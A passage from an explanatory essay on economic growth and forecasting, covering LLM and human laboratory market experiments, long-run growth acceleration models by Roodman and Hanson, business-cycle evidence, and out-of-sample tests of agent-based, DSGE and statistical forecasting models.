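A single capable forecaster did not reliably calm a market either. Gemini 3 Flash always forecast 60 among its own copies, but when placed with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it began to predict what the others would forecast instead. It earned 535 points a period, compared with 388 for the others, and made the swings worse. GPT-5 Mini also switched to following the trend, but more cautiously, earning 320 points and dampening the swings. These results only partly test the argument that people who foresee a cycle will trade against it and weaken it, because the experiment rewarded accurate forecasts and gave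 nobody a way to bet on a crash.

Other experiments found calmer behaviour. In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), language models traded in a classic bubble experiment, and prices stayed near the asset's true value with only muted bubbles. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) found that language models copied other investors less than people do, and suggested that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. Such results seem to depend on the models and the task. For example, *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) found that models deciding how much inventory to order learned inconsistently from their results and sometimes got worse. All these models are older than today's leading ones, which may behave differently.

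### From the laboratory to growth

Laboratory markets settled most reliably when people used up what they bought, conditions repeated, and mistakes soon cost money. Resale, long delays, and strong links between markets made swings more likely. Many real industries have both stabilizing and destabilizing features. If chip makers all expect high prices and build factories, the extra chips lower the price, which should correct their optimism. But the factories take years to build, much as deliveries take weeks in the beer distribution game, and in the meantime the same optimism can push up the companies' shares.

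None of these experiments tests long-run growth. Smith noted that he had held supply and demand constant to give the market time to reach equilibrium, and that real markets seldom get this chance. The traders also do not accumulate capital or invent anything. A session lasts a few hours, whereas an economy in the Solow model takes about 13 years to close half the gap to its steady state.

The experimenter also knows the right answer, whether $2.00 or 60, before the experiment begins, and participants can find it by calculation or trial and error. Arthur's investor in a new technology may have no right answer to find. A laboratory test of Arthur's argument would have to let participants discover things that the experimenter had not built into the experiment.

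As Farmer suggests, experiments can still help modellers choose behavioural rules. Laboratory results give some support to a model in which investors follow trends and farmers do not. But modellers would have to estimate the strength of the trend-following from real markets, since it varied even among groups in the same experiment.

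## What the historical record of growth shows

A growth model should explain three facts from the historical record: the richest economies have grown steadily since the late nineteenth century, world growth sped up over the ten thousand years before that, and recessions keep interrupting growth.

### Steady growth in a changing economy

US output per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, according to Jones. After inflation, it rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. A forecaster in 1929 who extended the trend of the previous half-century would have missed output per person in 1987 by only about 5 per cent. Growth stayed this steady even as the share of American workers who farmed fell from about half in 1870 to fewer than 2 per cent today. Davidson (2021) notes in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that growth was less regular in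 England and in Western Europe as a whole. It has been far less stable in poorer countries.

Growth theory gives only limited support to the reading that the US economy has stayed close to its balanced growth path. In Jones's account, most US growth since 1950 came from forces that cannot last, such as longer schooling. The steady 2 per cent growth rate would then be partly a coincidence. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, adds that standard models produce steady growth only if the modeller assumes that some input grows at a fixed rate. Population is the natural candidate, but US population growth fell from 2.9 per cent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 per cent in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of output per person.

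The steady line could also be the average of many separate jumps. Suppose an economy has 100 industries of equal size, and each has a one-in-five chance every year of an innovation that raises its output by 10 per cent. Each industry grows in jumps, but the whole economy grows by 1.6 to 2.4 per cent in about two years out of three.

Averaging does not explain why the chance of an innovation should stay at one in five for 150 years. In most models of invention, the quantity, quality or variety of goods must rise exponentially, which happens only if new ideas build on old ones to exactly the right degree. Horii (2025), in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, assumes instead that a constant number of new goods appears each year. A simple example shows how this could sustain steady growth. People divide their spending equally among 20 goods, and each year a new good replaces the oldest. In each of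 a good's first four years, its price falls and people buy 10 per cent more of it. A fifth of all spending therefore always goes to goods whose sales are growing by 10 per cent. Statisticians weight each good by its share of spending, so they would record growth of 2 per cent a year indefinitely.

Growth may not be exponential. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by equal steps instead of equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and rises by 1.3 a year, it doubles in 77 years, and by then its growth rate has halved. In Philippon's account, increases in the size of the steps around 1650, 1830 and 1930 kept growth from fading away over the centuries. Philippon, Callum Jones and David López-Salido again found more support for the additive model in *Is Growth Additive?*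 (2026), even though they gave it a low probability at the start. If they are right, the United States has not been on a balanced growth path, and has only appeared to be on one because the steps occasionally got bigger.

Aghion and Howitt built an equilibrium model in which constant business failures produce steady average growth, and Dosi and colleagues got the same result from a model without equilibrium. The steadiness of US growth therefore favours neither kind of model.

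### Ten thousand years of acceleration

World growth was much slower before the nineteenth century. The first two columns of figures come from the textbook chapter *The Reality of Economic Growth*, and the growth rates are calculated from them.

| Year | World population (millions) | Output per person | Yearly growth of world output since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | $130 | |
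| AD 1 | 170 | $135 | 0.07% |
| 1500 | 425 | $175 | 0.08% |
| 1800 | 900 | $250 | 0.37% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | $850 | 1.8% |
| 1950 | 2,515 | $2,030 | 2.6% |

Davidson explains both the acceleration and the later steadiness by a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, the ideas raised output, and the extra output fed more people. According to Coefficient Giving's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, for most of history better ways to grow wheat or raise sheep led to larger populations, with little gain in living standards. Around 1880, people in the richest countries began to have fewer children as they got richer, which broke the loop. Capital and technology could not speed up growth by themselves, so it settled at a steady rate, with a growing number of researchers offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The timing fits, since growth at the frontier stopped speeding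 up around 1900, though the economists who built these models already knew that. Automation might restore the loop if machines could replace the missing people.

Roodman describes the acceleration with one equation:

growth rate of output = s × Y^B,

where Y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, growth is steady. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster. Using estimates of world output since 10,000 BC, Roodman puts B at 0.55. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by 46 per cent, so the next doubling takes only 68 per cent as long. The times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 3.2 times the length of the first. World output last doubled between 2000 and 2019, and at that pace it would become infinite around 2060.

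In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same kind of equation to 2,000 years of population figures. They predicted an infinite population on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead began to slow around 1975, so the equation's fit to a long record did not make it reliable even two decades ahead.

Roodman's version adds random shocks, so actual history is one of many that could have happened. In simulations starting in 10,000 BC, actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles, and the median date for infinite output is 2047. In simulations starting a million years ago, only one of 99 histories took off, and the rest never escaped decline. The infinity, which Roodman does not take literally, could mean that growth will speed up greatly or that the system will collapse. Roodman concludes that the world economy may be less stable than the past two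 centuries suggest.

The economist Robin Hanson divides the history of growth into separate regimes, each with its own constant growth rate. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he estimates that world output doubles every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming, and eventually every 6.3 years under industry. His curve differs from the data by 1.7 per cent on average, compared with 10 per cent for a single accelerating curve, although it has more adjustable numbers. Roodman objects that Hanson's formula, taken literally, implies that industrial growth was already under way among our ape-like ancestors but was too small to notice. Hanson suggests another interpretation, in which a faster regime becomes possible only once the economy is large enough.

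Both curves imply faster growth than the world economy has had. In Hanson's, the industrial regime overtakes the older one in 2020, which implies growth of about 5.5 per cent that year. Roodman's median date, leaving aside the random shocks, implies about 6.5 per cent in 2019. Actual growth averaged 3.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019. Davidson's account fits this shortfall best, because the broken loop explains why growth stopped accelerating.

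Estimates of output before 1800 are probably too imprecise to show whether growth accelerated smoothly or in steps. In the table, growth is almost the same before and after AD 1, which fits Hanson's farming regime. If growth had accelerated smoothly with B at 0.55, it would have been about four times as fast in the second period. But if output was 80 per cent higher in 5000 BC and 40 per cent lower in AD 1 than the table shows, growth more than doubled between the two periods. Errors of that size are quite possible, since Roodman's population ranges are 75 per cent either way in AD 1 and 100 per cent in 10,000 BC.

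Early incomes are even less certain, because researchers mostly infer them from population. Hanson used figures by the economic historian Brad De Long, who assumed that a modern link between income and population growth also held in the distant past. By that method, average income rose from $404 to $494 between AD 1 and 1000. Angus Maddison, whose estimates Roodman uses, later estimated that it fell slightly. Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income rose and fell with population, so world income in his data drops in the century of the Black Death, when European incomes probably rose. One of Hanson's two earliest figures, half a million people, comes from a 1984 calculation. Roodman found that the inputs to that calculation actually give 9.65 million.

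Roodman checked the effect of such errors by raising or lowering all the early figures together, and the median date stayed between 2043 and 2050. This check does not help to choose between Roodman's curve and Hanson's, because shifting them all in the same direction cannot create or remove steps in the early figures.

The acceleration counts against treating 2 per cent as a natural rate of growth, but not against equilibrium models in general. Oded Galor and David Weil built one that covers the long stagnation, the industrial revolution and the fall in birth rates. Another, by Gary Becker, Kevin Murphy and Robert Tamura, has a poor equilibrium and a rich one, and luck can affect which one an economy reaches.

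### Where recessions come from

Since 1950 the US economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year, give or take 2.5 percentage points, as Bouchaud notes. Most economists attribute these ups and downs to random shocks, according to the Philadelphia Fed (2020), but they struggle to say which ones. The shocks they can identify look too small to explain the recessions that follow. Ben Bernanke, who later chaired the Federal Reserve, described this as a puzzle of small shocks and large cycles. Standard models account for it with shocks that fade slowly, so their effects build up. If they faded at once, the business cycle in these models would almost disappear.

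Beaudry, Galizia and Portier (2018), in *Putting the Cycle Back into Business Cycle Analysis*, argue that the economy itself produces much of the business cycle. They used spectra to measure how much waves of different lengths contribute to the variation in US data since 1947. The spectra for hours worked, unemployment and the use of factory capacity all peaked at nine to ten years. Economists had usually looked only at waves of up to eight years. Recessions showed a similar rhythm, with another most likely nine or ten years after the last.

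Their explanation involves credit and durable goods. When households buy more houses and cars, unemployment falls, loans become safer and banks charge less for them, so other households buy more too. Eventually people own enough, purchases fall, and the process reverses. In the version of the model that best fitted the data, this produces a cycle of about nine and a half years without any shocks. Shocks still make the cycle irregular, but they don't have to last, and their estimated persistence was close to zero.

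This is still an equilibrium model. Its households have rational expectations, and nobody can profit by trading against the cycle, even when it is perfectly predictable.

The result depends on which waves the model has to match. When Beaudry and colleagues included waves of up to 25 years, more than 80 per cent of a shock survived from one quarter to the next, and outside shocks again drove most of the cycle. They argue that the longest waves reflect slow changes, such as demographic shifts, which a model of recessions does not need to explain. They also say that one model cannot settle the question.

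In *Turning Point and Oscillatory Cycles*, Kulish and Pagan (2019) reanalysed the same data and found that the nine-to-ten-year wave accounts for only 0.9 per cent of the variation in hours. The peak vanished when they smoothed the spectrum differently. The original method also produced a similar peak in a series they had simulated with no cycle. Beaudry and colleagues had run a related test 1,000 times and got a peak as large as the real one in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The small share of variation seems to me the more serious objection.

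The recession dates are weaker evidence than they look. Beaudry and colleagues counted any recession within several quarters of each date, so a nine-month recession can count as an event lasting about three years. Using the actual dates, Kulish and Pagan found that the chance of another recession was highest after about four and a half years, and not very high even then.

Seventy years of data contain only about seven ten-year cycles. *Modeling Long Cycles* (Kang and Marmer, 2020) introduces a test for data with so few cycles. The test could not rule out long cycles in output per person, unemployment or hours worked, though this is weaker evidence than detecting them. It did reject long cycles in share prices and in the extra interest that risky borrowers pay. The second rejection poses a problem for the model of Beaudry and colleagues, which relies on lending risk and employment moving through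 the cycle together.

In *Business-Cycle Anatomy*, Angeletos, Collard and Dellas (2020) used ten US data series from 1955 to 2017 to construct the shock that best explains short-run movements in unemployment, then did the same for output, hours and investment. The four shocks were nearly the same, and each explains about three-quarters of the short-run variation in the variable it was built to explain. This common shock has little to do with productivity, which counts against technology as the main cause. It explains less than a tenth of the movement in inflation, which counts against the textbook surge in demand. It also explains little of the long-run variation in output, which is some evidence against the idea that ordinary slumps do large and lasting damage to growth.

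Angeletos and colleagues do not identify an event behind this shock, and they allow that it may represent many different triggers that spread through the economy in the same way. Statistically, it is a combination of movements that a linear equation failed to predict from the previous two quarters. A crash that built up inside the economy, as in Farmer's model of bank borrowing, could also appear as this kind of shock. Angeletos and colleagues also looked at waves of up to eight years, which leaves out the peak that Beaudry and colleagues consider most important.

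### One history, several models

Even a much better record might not distinguish between some of these explanations. Beaudry and colleagues estimated a second version of their model, in which the cycle dies out if the shocks stop and any disturbance halves in about nine quarters. It fitted the data on hours nearly as well as the first version, in which the cycle sustains itself, though with a flatter peak. But making the shocks 1 per cent smaller reduces fluctuations in hours by 1 per cent in the second version and increases them by about 0.45 per cent in the first, because shocks interrupt the self-sustaining cycle.

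The best way to test models of very long-run growth would be to compare them with a second, independent history. Roodman considered treating Eurasia, Africa and the Americas as separate economies before about 1500, when they had little contact, and checking whether the larger ones grew faster. But Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that its record is hardly independent of the world's, and the population estimates Roodman uses for the Americas before 1500 cover only seven dates in more than eleven thousand years.

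## Forecast tests over quarters and a few years

Several models can fit the same history, and a model with enough adjustable coefficients will fit accidents of the past as well as lasting patterns. For example, a curve with ten coefficients can pass exactly through ten data points and still miss the eleventh badly. Economists therefore also test models on data not used to fit them. In an out-of-sample test, the forecaster fits a model to data up to some quarter, forecasts the quarters after it, and compares the forecasts with what happened, then moves the cutoff forward and repeats the process.

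### How forecasters keep score

The usual measure of accuracy is the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √(average of (forecast − outcome)²).

Three forecasts that miss by 1, 1 and 4 percentage points have an average miss of 2 but an RMSE of 2.4, because squaring the misses gives the large one more weight.

An error of 2.4 is hard to judge without a benchmark. The simplest is an autoregression, which predicts next quarter's growth from this quarter's. If the rule is 0.3 + 0.4 × current growth, growth of 1 per cent leads to forecasts of 0.7, then 0.58, then values ever closer to 0.5. A vector autoregression forecasts several series at once, each from the latest values of all of them. The one-variable version is hard to beat, even though neither model contains any economic theory.

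### A simulated Austria

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, simulated Austria's economy with one agent for each of its 8.8 million people and each of its more than half a million firms. The firms belong to 62 industries and use inputs in fixed proportions. The numbers of people in and out of work come from census data, the number of firms in each industry comes from business records, and the input proportions come from input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other.

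At the start of each simulated quarter, firms and households forecast output and inflation with autoregressions, which they re-estimate as new data arrive. Random shocks then affect these expectations, foreign trade, government spending and the euro-area economy. Firms borrow, hire and produce. Customers searching for sellers are more likely to visit large firms and those with low prices, so some firms may end up with unsold goods. A firm whose debts exceed its assets goes bankrupt. Its workers may then lose their income, and its bank may lend less. Poledna and colleagues ran the model 500 times from each starting point and averaged the results.

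Poledna and colleagues used 39 starting quarters, from early 2010 to late 2019, and forecast up to 12 quarters ahead. They compared their model with an autoregression, a vector autoregression with eight series, a standard DSGE model of Austria and the euro area, and a vector error correction model. The last of these adds lasting relationships between the levels of the series, such as any tendency of exports to keep pace with output abroad. The table gives each model's RMSE for Austrian GDP in per cent. The figures in the last three rows come from the percentage differences they report.

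| Model | 1 quarter | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector autoregression | 0.45 | 1.78 | 4.06 | 5.83 |
| Autoregression | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.12 | 2.89 |
| DSGE model | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.16 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.19 | 2.97 |
| Vector error correction model | 0.40 | 0.77 | 1.34 | 2.06 |

At 12 quarters, the agent-based model's error was 49 per cent below that of the vector autoregression, but the p-value was 0.50. If the two methods were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap this large about half the time. Only 28 of the starting quarters allowed a full 12-quarter forecast, and those forecasts overlap, so the test period contains little more than three separate three-year spans.

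The vector autoregression was also a weak benchmark. It has 72 coefficients, which Poledna and colleagues first estimated from 53 quarters of data. The autoregression has two coefficients and made half the error. At 12 quarters, the agent-based model was 3 per cent worse than the autoregression and the DSGE model was 4 per cent better, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.97 for both). The error correction model, which is purely statistical, had the smallest GDP errors at every horizon, though it did worse than the vector autoregression on inflation at most horizons.

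The agent-based model and the autoregression probably perform almost equally well because the simulated people forecast with autoregressions themselves. Firms plan their output from these forecasts, so the growth they expect largely happens as long as they can get workers and materials. Poledna and colleagues add that the model's fluctuations are usually moderate. Its markets tend to be close to clearing, and people's expectations drift towards a state in which their simple rules are right about the average and persistence of growth and inflation. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the claim that real economies seldom settle, because the agent-based model mostly does settle.

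Results for other variables were mixed. The DSGE model's interest rate errors were two and a half to three times those of the autoregression, a significant difference. The agent-based model could also forecast individual industries. It forecast construction somewhat better than a vector autoregression did, but its three-year error for real estate was 3.7 times that of the vector autoregression, partly because the national accounts include estimated rents for people who own their homes.

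Poledna and colleagues then gave all the models the actual path of Austria's trade, and gave all but the DSGE model the actual path of government spending too. The autoregression's three-year error for GDP halved to 1.44 per cent, so about half of the original error came from not knowing what trade and public spending would do. With these data, the DSGE model's GDP error was 33 per cent below the autoregression's, which was a significant difference. The agent-based model's was 12 per cent below, which was not. But the DSGE model's inflation forecasts became much worse.

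Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because they rely on revised data and on Austrian input-output tables that appear four or five years late. Poledna and colleagues say they mainly wanted to know how well the model fits the Austrian economy.

### Other countries and newer models

DSGE models have a longer forecasting record, and it is mixed too. Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoglu and Rossi, in *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?*, used only data available at the time of each forecast. For output growth, autoregressions were typically best at short horizons and the DSGE model at long ones, while the reverse was true for inflation. None of the models produced efficient forecasts, meaning that forecasters could have improved them all with information they already had. The ranking of the models also changed over time.

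Wiese, Kaszowska-Mojsa and colleagues (2024) reported the most impressive result for agent-based models in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model*. They extended the Austrian model with a housing market, several banks, and firms that plan to produce more than their present resources allow, and ran it for 38 OECD countries from 20 starting quarters between 2013 and 2017. The original model's GDP errors were 3 to 12 per cent larger than an autoregression's, depending on the horizon, while the extended model's were 38 to 63 per cent smaller.

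Wiese and colleagues reported these large gains without comparing their model with a DSGE model or a vector autoregression. They chose to estimate the seven parameters that seemed to improve forecasts most. If they judged that improvement on the test years, the test was not fully out-of-sample.

Wiese and colleagues' scoring method may matter too. They scored every run separately and took the median error, whereas Poledna and colleagues averaged 500 runs and scored the average. Scoring runs separately penalises a model whose runs vary a lot. If two models have the same average forecast, but one varies from run to run as much as the real economy does and the other hardly varies, the steadier model's error will be about 29 per cent smaller (1 − 1/√2). This could account for part of the gain if the autoregression's runs included random shocks.

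The Bank of Canada has its own agent-based model. According to *CANVAS* (2022), the model is meant to help develop the bank's next generation of models, alongside the two large conventional ones the bank relies on for projections. A later version of *CANVAS* reports forecasts competitive with those of a vector autoregression and a DSGE model.

A much smaller model has also done well in Austria. Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, used about 2,000 simulated workers and a single input-output table for each forecast. The workers start firms where they see unmet demand, and firms close when their wealth falls below zero. Once the simulated economy has settled into a pattern that matches the table, it runs freely for 12 months, and its growth over that period is the forecast for the following year. *The Free-Market Algorithm* (2026) compares the average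 size of the model's errors with those of WIFO, an Austrian research institute, and the European Commission. The last row is calculated from the other two.

| Average miss, in percentage points | Jaraiz's model | WIFO | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine years | 1.22 | 0.91 | 1.15 |
| Five years without a crisis | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| The other four years | 2.22 | 1.45 | 1.69 |

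Over all nine years the model came last, though it was slightly more accurate than WIFO in the five calm years, which Jaraiz stresses. A forecaster does not know in advance which years will be calm. The model also overestimated growth by an average of 3.7 points a year in Germany and 2.8 in France. Jaraiz estimated no parameters but set some by hand, including an unemployment benefit of 80 per cent of the last wage in every country. Poledna and colleagues put the Austrian rate at 55 per cent of net income.

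Agent-based modellers hope to do better in crises. *Forecasting economic crises* (Hommes and Poledna, 2026) applies an agent-based model of the euro area to the Great Recession, the sovereign debt crisis and the pandemic. Hommes and Poledna argue that economists usually solve DSGE models by approximating them near a steady state, which suppresses the feedback that produces a crisis. But they published after all three crises were over, so they knew what a successful model would have to show.

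Equilibrium models are also being used to generate training data for neural networks. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) describes a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, trained largely on DSGE simulations. In a test on data from late 2017 to mid-2025, it matched or beat a vector autoregression on all seven variables by one measure of accuracy. The largest gain was for the interest rate, where the transformer's accuracy was 71 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the vector autoregression. By a second measure, which scores the probabilities a model gives to different outcomes, the vector autoregression did slightly better for wages and hours worked.

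Farmer, who worked on the 38-country model, wrote in 2025 that agent-based models can match mainstream ones, but that it "remains an open question" whether they can outperform them. His team was then comparing its model with more advanced statistical methods across many countries. The newer results do not settle the question because the gains are either small or come from tests that used weak benchmarks or selected years.

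### The pandemic forecast

On 8 May 2020, Farmer and his colleagues in Oxford predicted that UK output would fall by 21.5 per cent in the second quarter because of the pandemic. The measured fall was 22.1 per cent. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona (2024), in *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models*, report that most public and private institutions made less accurate forecasts.

The team began by estimating how much each industry would lose directly. They used a US database of how close together people in each occupation work, and other data on who could work from home. They used an Italian list of critical industries to identify who would probably have to go to work anyway. They estimated the fall in demand from a 2006 US Congressional Budget Office study of what a flu epidemic might do.

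They then simulated how these losses would spread from day to day. An industry kept producing as before unless it ran short of workers, customers or essential inputs. Stocks of materials delayed the input shortages. When an industry cut production, its customers might run out of supplies, and its suppliers lost orders.

The model's main innovation was to use industry experts' judgments of which inputs each industry could do without for two months. A steel mill needs iron, coke and energy, but it can run for a while without its canteen or management consultants. The table shows why this matters for an imaginary mill where coke makes up 10 per cent of costs and catering 1 per cent.

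| Assumption about inputs | Steel output if coke supplies halve | Steel output if catering falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed proportions for every input | falls by 50% | falls by 90% |
| Elasticity of substitution of one | falls by 7% | falls by 2% |
| Fixed proportions for essential inputs only | falls by 50% | does not change |

A closed canteen would stop the mill if every input were needed in fixed proportions, while losing half its coke would hardly affect its output with an elasticity of one. Over two months, the third assumption is the most realistic, because firms have little time to find substitutes but can postpone what they do not urgently need. The model had no prices, which did little harm over so short a period, and the team warned at the time that the model could not forecast inflation.

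Farmer's team later checked the forecast and found that it had mostly succeeded for the right reasons, with some luck in a few places. The industry-level forecasts were reasonably good, and the results were not very sensitive to the parameters the team had guessed. Bounded rationality and learning contributed little to the forecast's accuracy. Farmer remarks that the model was in a sense not even agent-based, because no agents made decisions. An equilibrium model with the same input requirements and stocks might have been as accurate.

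One success in such an extreme event is weak evidence about forecasts in normal times. By 8 May the lockdown had already begun, so the forecasters knew the cause of the slump and roughly which industries it would hit. Forecasters get no such notice before an ordinary recession. Prices and interest rates, which the model left out, also matter more over several years than over two months. The forecast missed by 0.6 percentage points, which is excellent when output falls by 22 per cent, but is larger than a simple autoregression's typical error of 0.5 one quarter ahead in the Austrian test.

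### Too many free parameters

An agent-based modeller chooses the behavioural rules and many of the numbers in them, known as free parameters. The economist Christopher Sims wrote in 1980 of a "wilderness of bounded rationality". Poledna and colleagues accept that a model with enough free parameters could produce almost any result.

Their answer is to take the numbers from data. Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona distinguish two ways to do this. Calibration sets the parameters that govern the whole model, such as how much sellers cut the price of an unsold flat. Initialisation gives each agent a realistic starting position, such as a household's income or a firm's suppliers. Data can also replace a rule. For a model of the pandemic in New York, Pangallo, del Rio-Chanona and others used mobile phone records of where people went, so they did not need to invent rules for commuting or taking children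 to school.

Farmer helped to build a model of the Washington housing market. The team set the parameters for each part separately, without looking at the price history they wanted to explain. They used census data to set how much households spent on housing, and estate agents' records to set how sellers changed their prices. Setting the parameters took more work than building the model. When the team simulated the years 1997 to 2010, the model produced a housing bubble that peaked somewhat too early and too high. This was not a true forecast, because the team supplied the actual interest rates, lending terms and migration for those years.

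Modellers who use microdata still have to make choices. Sources often conflict and must be reconciled. A US spending survey, for instance, leaves out the notional rent of home owners, which the national accounts include. Where data are missing, modellers make assumptions. Poledna and colleagues, for example, set the number of foreign customers at half the number of Austrian firms. Microdata also do not resolve the Lucas critique, since they record behaviour under past policies.

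DSGE models face a similar problem. Farmer notes that a standard one has 40 or 50 free parameters, while the post-war record has only about 300 quarters. The main series move together and change slowly, so they contain less information than 300 independent observations of each would. One of Farmer's students compressed them to about 500 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph. Economic theory narrows the range of plausible parameter values, but it cannot make up for so little data.

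Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona would keep a behavioural rule only if it improves the model's forecasts or makes the model more valid in some other way. The 38-country model suggests which rules might meet that standard. Wiese and colleagues used calibration to choose whether firms should make their own demand forecasts and whether they should adjust prices to their own sales and costs. In all 38 countries, calibration switched both rules off, so firms in the same industry expected the same growth. Letting firms differ in these ways did not help, at least for forecasting national totals.

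Out-of-sample tests guard against overfitting, but less well when modellers reuse the same test. A modeller who tries several versions and publishes the one that did best is in effect fitting the model to the test data. Poledna and colleagues and Jaraiz both tested their models on Austria in the 2010s after the decade was over. The UK forecast of May 2020 avoided this risk because it was made before anyone knew the outcome. According to Pangallo and del Rio-Chanona, it was the first demonstration that a data-driven agent-based model could forecast in this way.

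## Forecasting growth over five years and longer

The pandemic forecast was for one quarter ahead. Forecasts over five or fifty years face another difficulty if the economy never settles into equilibrium, because small mistakes about its present state can grow into large errors in the forecast.

### Weather and climate

In *Predictability of Complex Systems*, a review of the limits of forecasting, Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) explain that chaos allows short-term prediction but prevents long-term prediction. If a forecaster's estimate of output is wrong by 0.1 per cent and the error doubles every year, it will pass 10 per cent in under seven years. Better data that made the estimate ten times as accurate would delay this by only 3.3 years.

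Averages and ranges may still be predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. The chaotic rule 4x(1 − x), discussed earlier with impatient economies, is similar. Almost every path it produces averages 0.5 in the long run and spends a third of its time below 0.25. The chaos that theorists find in games and networks of firms therefore doesn't by itself rule out forecasts of average growth.

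Path dependence can make even the average unpredictable. In the urn of coloured balls, a player cannot forecast the final share of red at the start, but can forecast it quite well after watching a thousand draws.

New inventions cause a different problem, because they can produce outcomes that have never occurred. Even with perfect records, a forecaster in 1500 would have found nothing to suggest how fast the world economy would grow in the nineteenth century.

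### Falling back to the average

The simplest long-range forecast is that a country will keep growing at its recent rate. *Asiaphoria Meets Regression to the Mean* (Pritchett and Summers, 2014) tested this by comparing growth in output per person across decades in up to 142 countries.

| Decades compared | Correlation between growth rates |
|---|---|
| One decade and the next | 0.24 to 0.36 |
| One decade in between | 0.08 to 0.28 |
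| Two decades in between | −0.02 to 0.15 |

Even a correlation of 0.36 means that growth in one decade accounts for only 13 per cent of the variation in growth between countries in the next. The best forecast for a country is the world average plus about 0.3 of the country's past lead over that average. If the average is 2 per cent and a country has been growing at 8 per cent, its forecast for the next decade is 2 + 0.3 × 6, or 3.8 per cent. Booms last longer than slumps. Since 1980, countries have on average kept 0.44 of a lead over the world average but only 0.07 of a shortfall.

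Output per person in China grew by 9.7 per cent a year in the 2000s. Pritchett and Summers' equation, which also allows for poorer countries catching up, gave 5.0 per cent a year for 2013 to 2023 and 3.3 per cent for the decade after. For India it gave 4.2 and then 3.9 per cent. The OECD had forecast more than 6.5 per cent a year for both countries until 2030. Official figures now show growth from 2013 to 2023 of roughly 5.5 per cent a year in China and nearly 5 per cent in India. Both countries grew faster than the equation implied, but its estimates were closer than the OECD's forecast or an extrapolation of China's boom. This is only a weak test, because it covers two countries in a decade that included a pandemic.

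Extrapolation sometimes works extremely well. A forecaster who knew Denmark's income in 1910 and its growth rate at the time could have predicted its income in 2010 to within about 1 per cent. Pritchett and Summers point out that Denmark was already growing at close to the world average, so extrapolation and a return to the average gave the same answer. This may also explain why a forecaster in 1929 could have forecast so accurately for the United States.

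Professional forecasters expect differences in growth between countries to persist more than they do. In the forecasts of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 2014 to 2018, countries kept 48% of their past differences in growth, about twice as much as in the historical record. Ho and Mauro (2015) found widespread optimism in forecasts up to 20 years ahead. In a 2018 IMF working paper, Hellwig found that the IMF's long-range forecasts were little better than assuming that every country would grow at the historical world average.

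Pritchett and Summers conclude that lasting features of a country, such as its climate or institutions, affect its level of income more than its growth rate. The Solow model implies much the same. But growth in the Solow model slows gradually as capital accumulates, while growth in developing countries often changes abruptly. Brazil, for example, grew fast from 1967 to 1980 and then stagnated. Both an adaptive model that generates crises internally and an equilibrium model hit by a large shock could produce such a break, so growth's return to the average does not favour either kind of model.

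### Fifty and a hundred years ahead

Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, set out to measure how uncertain very long forecasts are. They used output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017, filtered out fluctuations shorter than about 15 years, and split what remained into two parts:

log of output per person = common world trend + the country's own gap.

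The gap tends to shrink, but for most countries it takes between 78 and 502 years to halve. The Solow model's 13 years is the time a country takes to halve its distance from its own steady state, which may lie well below the world trend.

The table gives ranges that should contain actual growth about two times in three. The last column shows how growth in those ranges would affect living standards.

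| | Yearly growth of output per person | Output per person at the end, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 50 years | 0.6% to 2.7% | 1.3 to 3.8 times |
| United States, 100 years | 0.7% to 2.6% | 2 to 13 times |
| World, 100 years | 1.1% to 3.0% | 3 to 19 times |

Good and bad decades partly cancel out over a century, which narrows the range for average growth. But the trend may also drift, which widens the range. A hundred years of data provide very little evidence of how much it drifts, so the model's estimate mostly reflects what Müller and colleagues assumed beforehand. When they assumed more drift, the forecasts became lower and more uncertain.

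They also tested the model on the past. Its forecasts from 1977 were too optimistic about how countries would do relative to the world trend, and about half the countries ended up in the lowest quarter of their predicted range. Forecasts from 1987 and 1997 did reasonably well. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* examined simpler statistical models over horizons of up to 50 years. Ranges meant to contain 68 per cent of outcomes did so for the typical country, but for some countries they were much too narrow or too wide.

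Such ranges are based on the assumption that growth will vary about as much in the future as it has since 1900. They give almost no probability to an acceleration like that of the nineteenth century, or to the explosive growth in some forecasts of AI.

### Measuring capabilities from exports

Statistical models of this kind don't use information about what a country makes. Researchers in a field called economic complexity think this information can improve growth forecasts. They assume that each product requires a particular combination of capabilities, such as skills, institutions and specialised equipment. They can't list a country's capabilities directly, but they can infer something about them from its exports.

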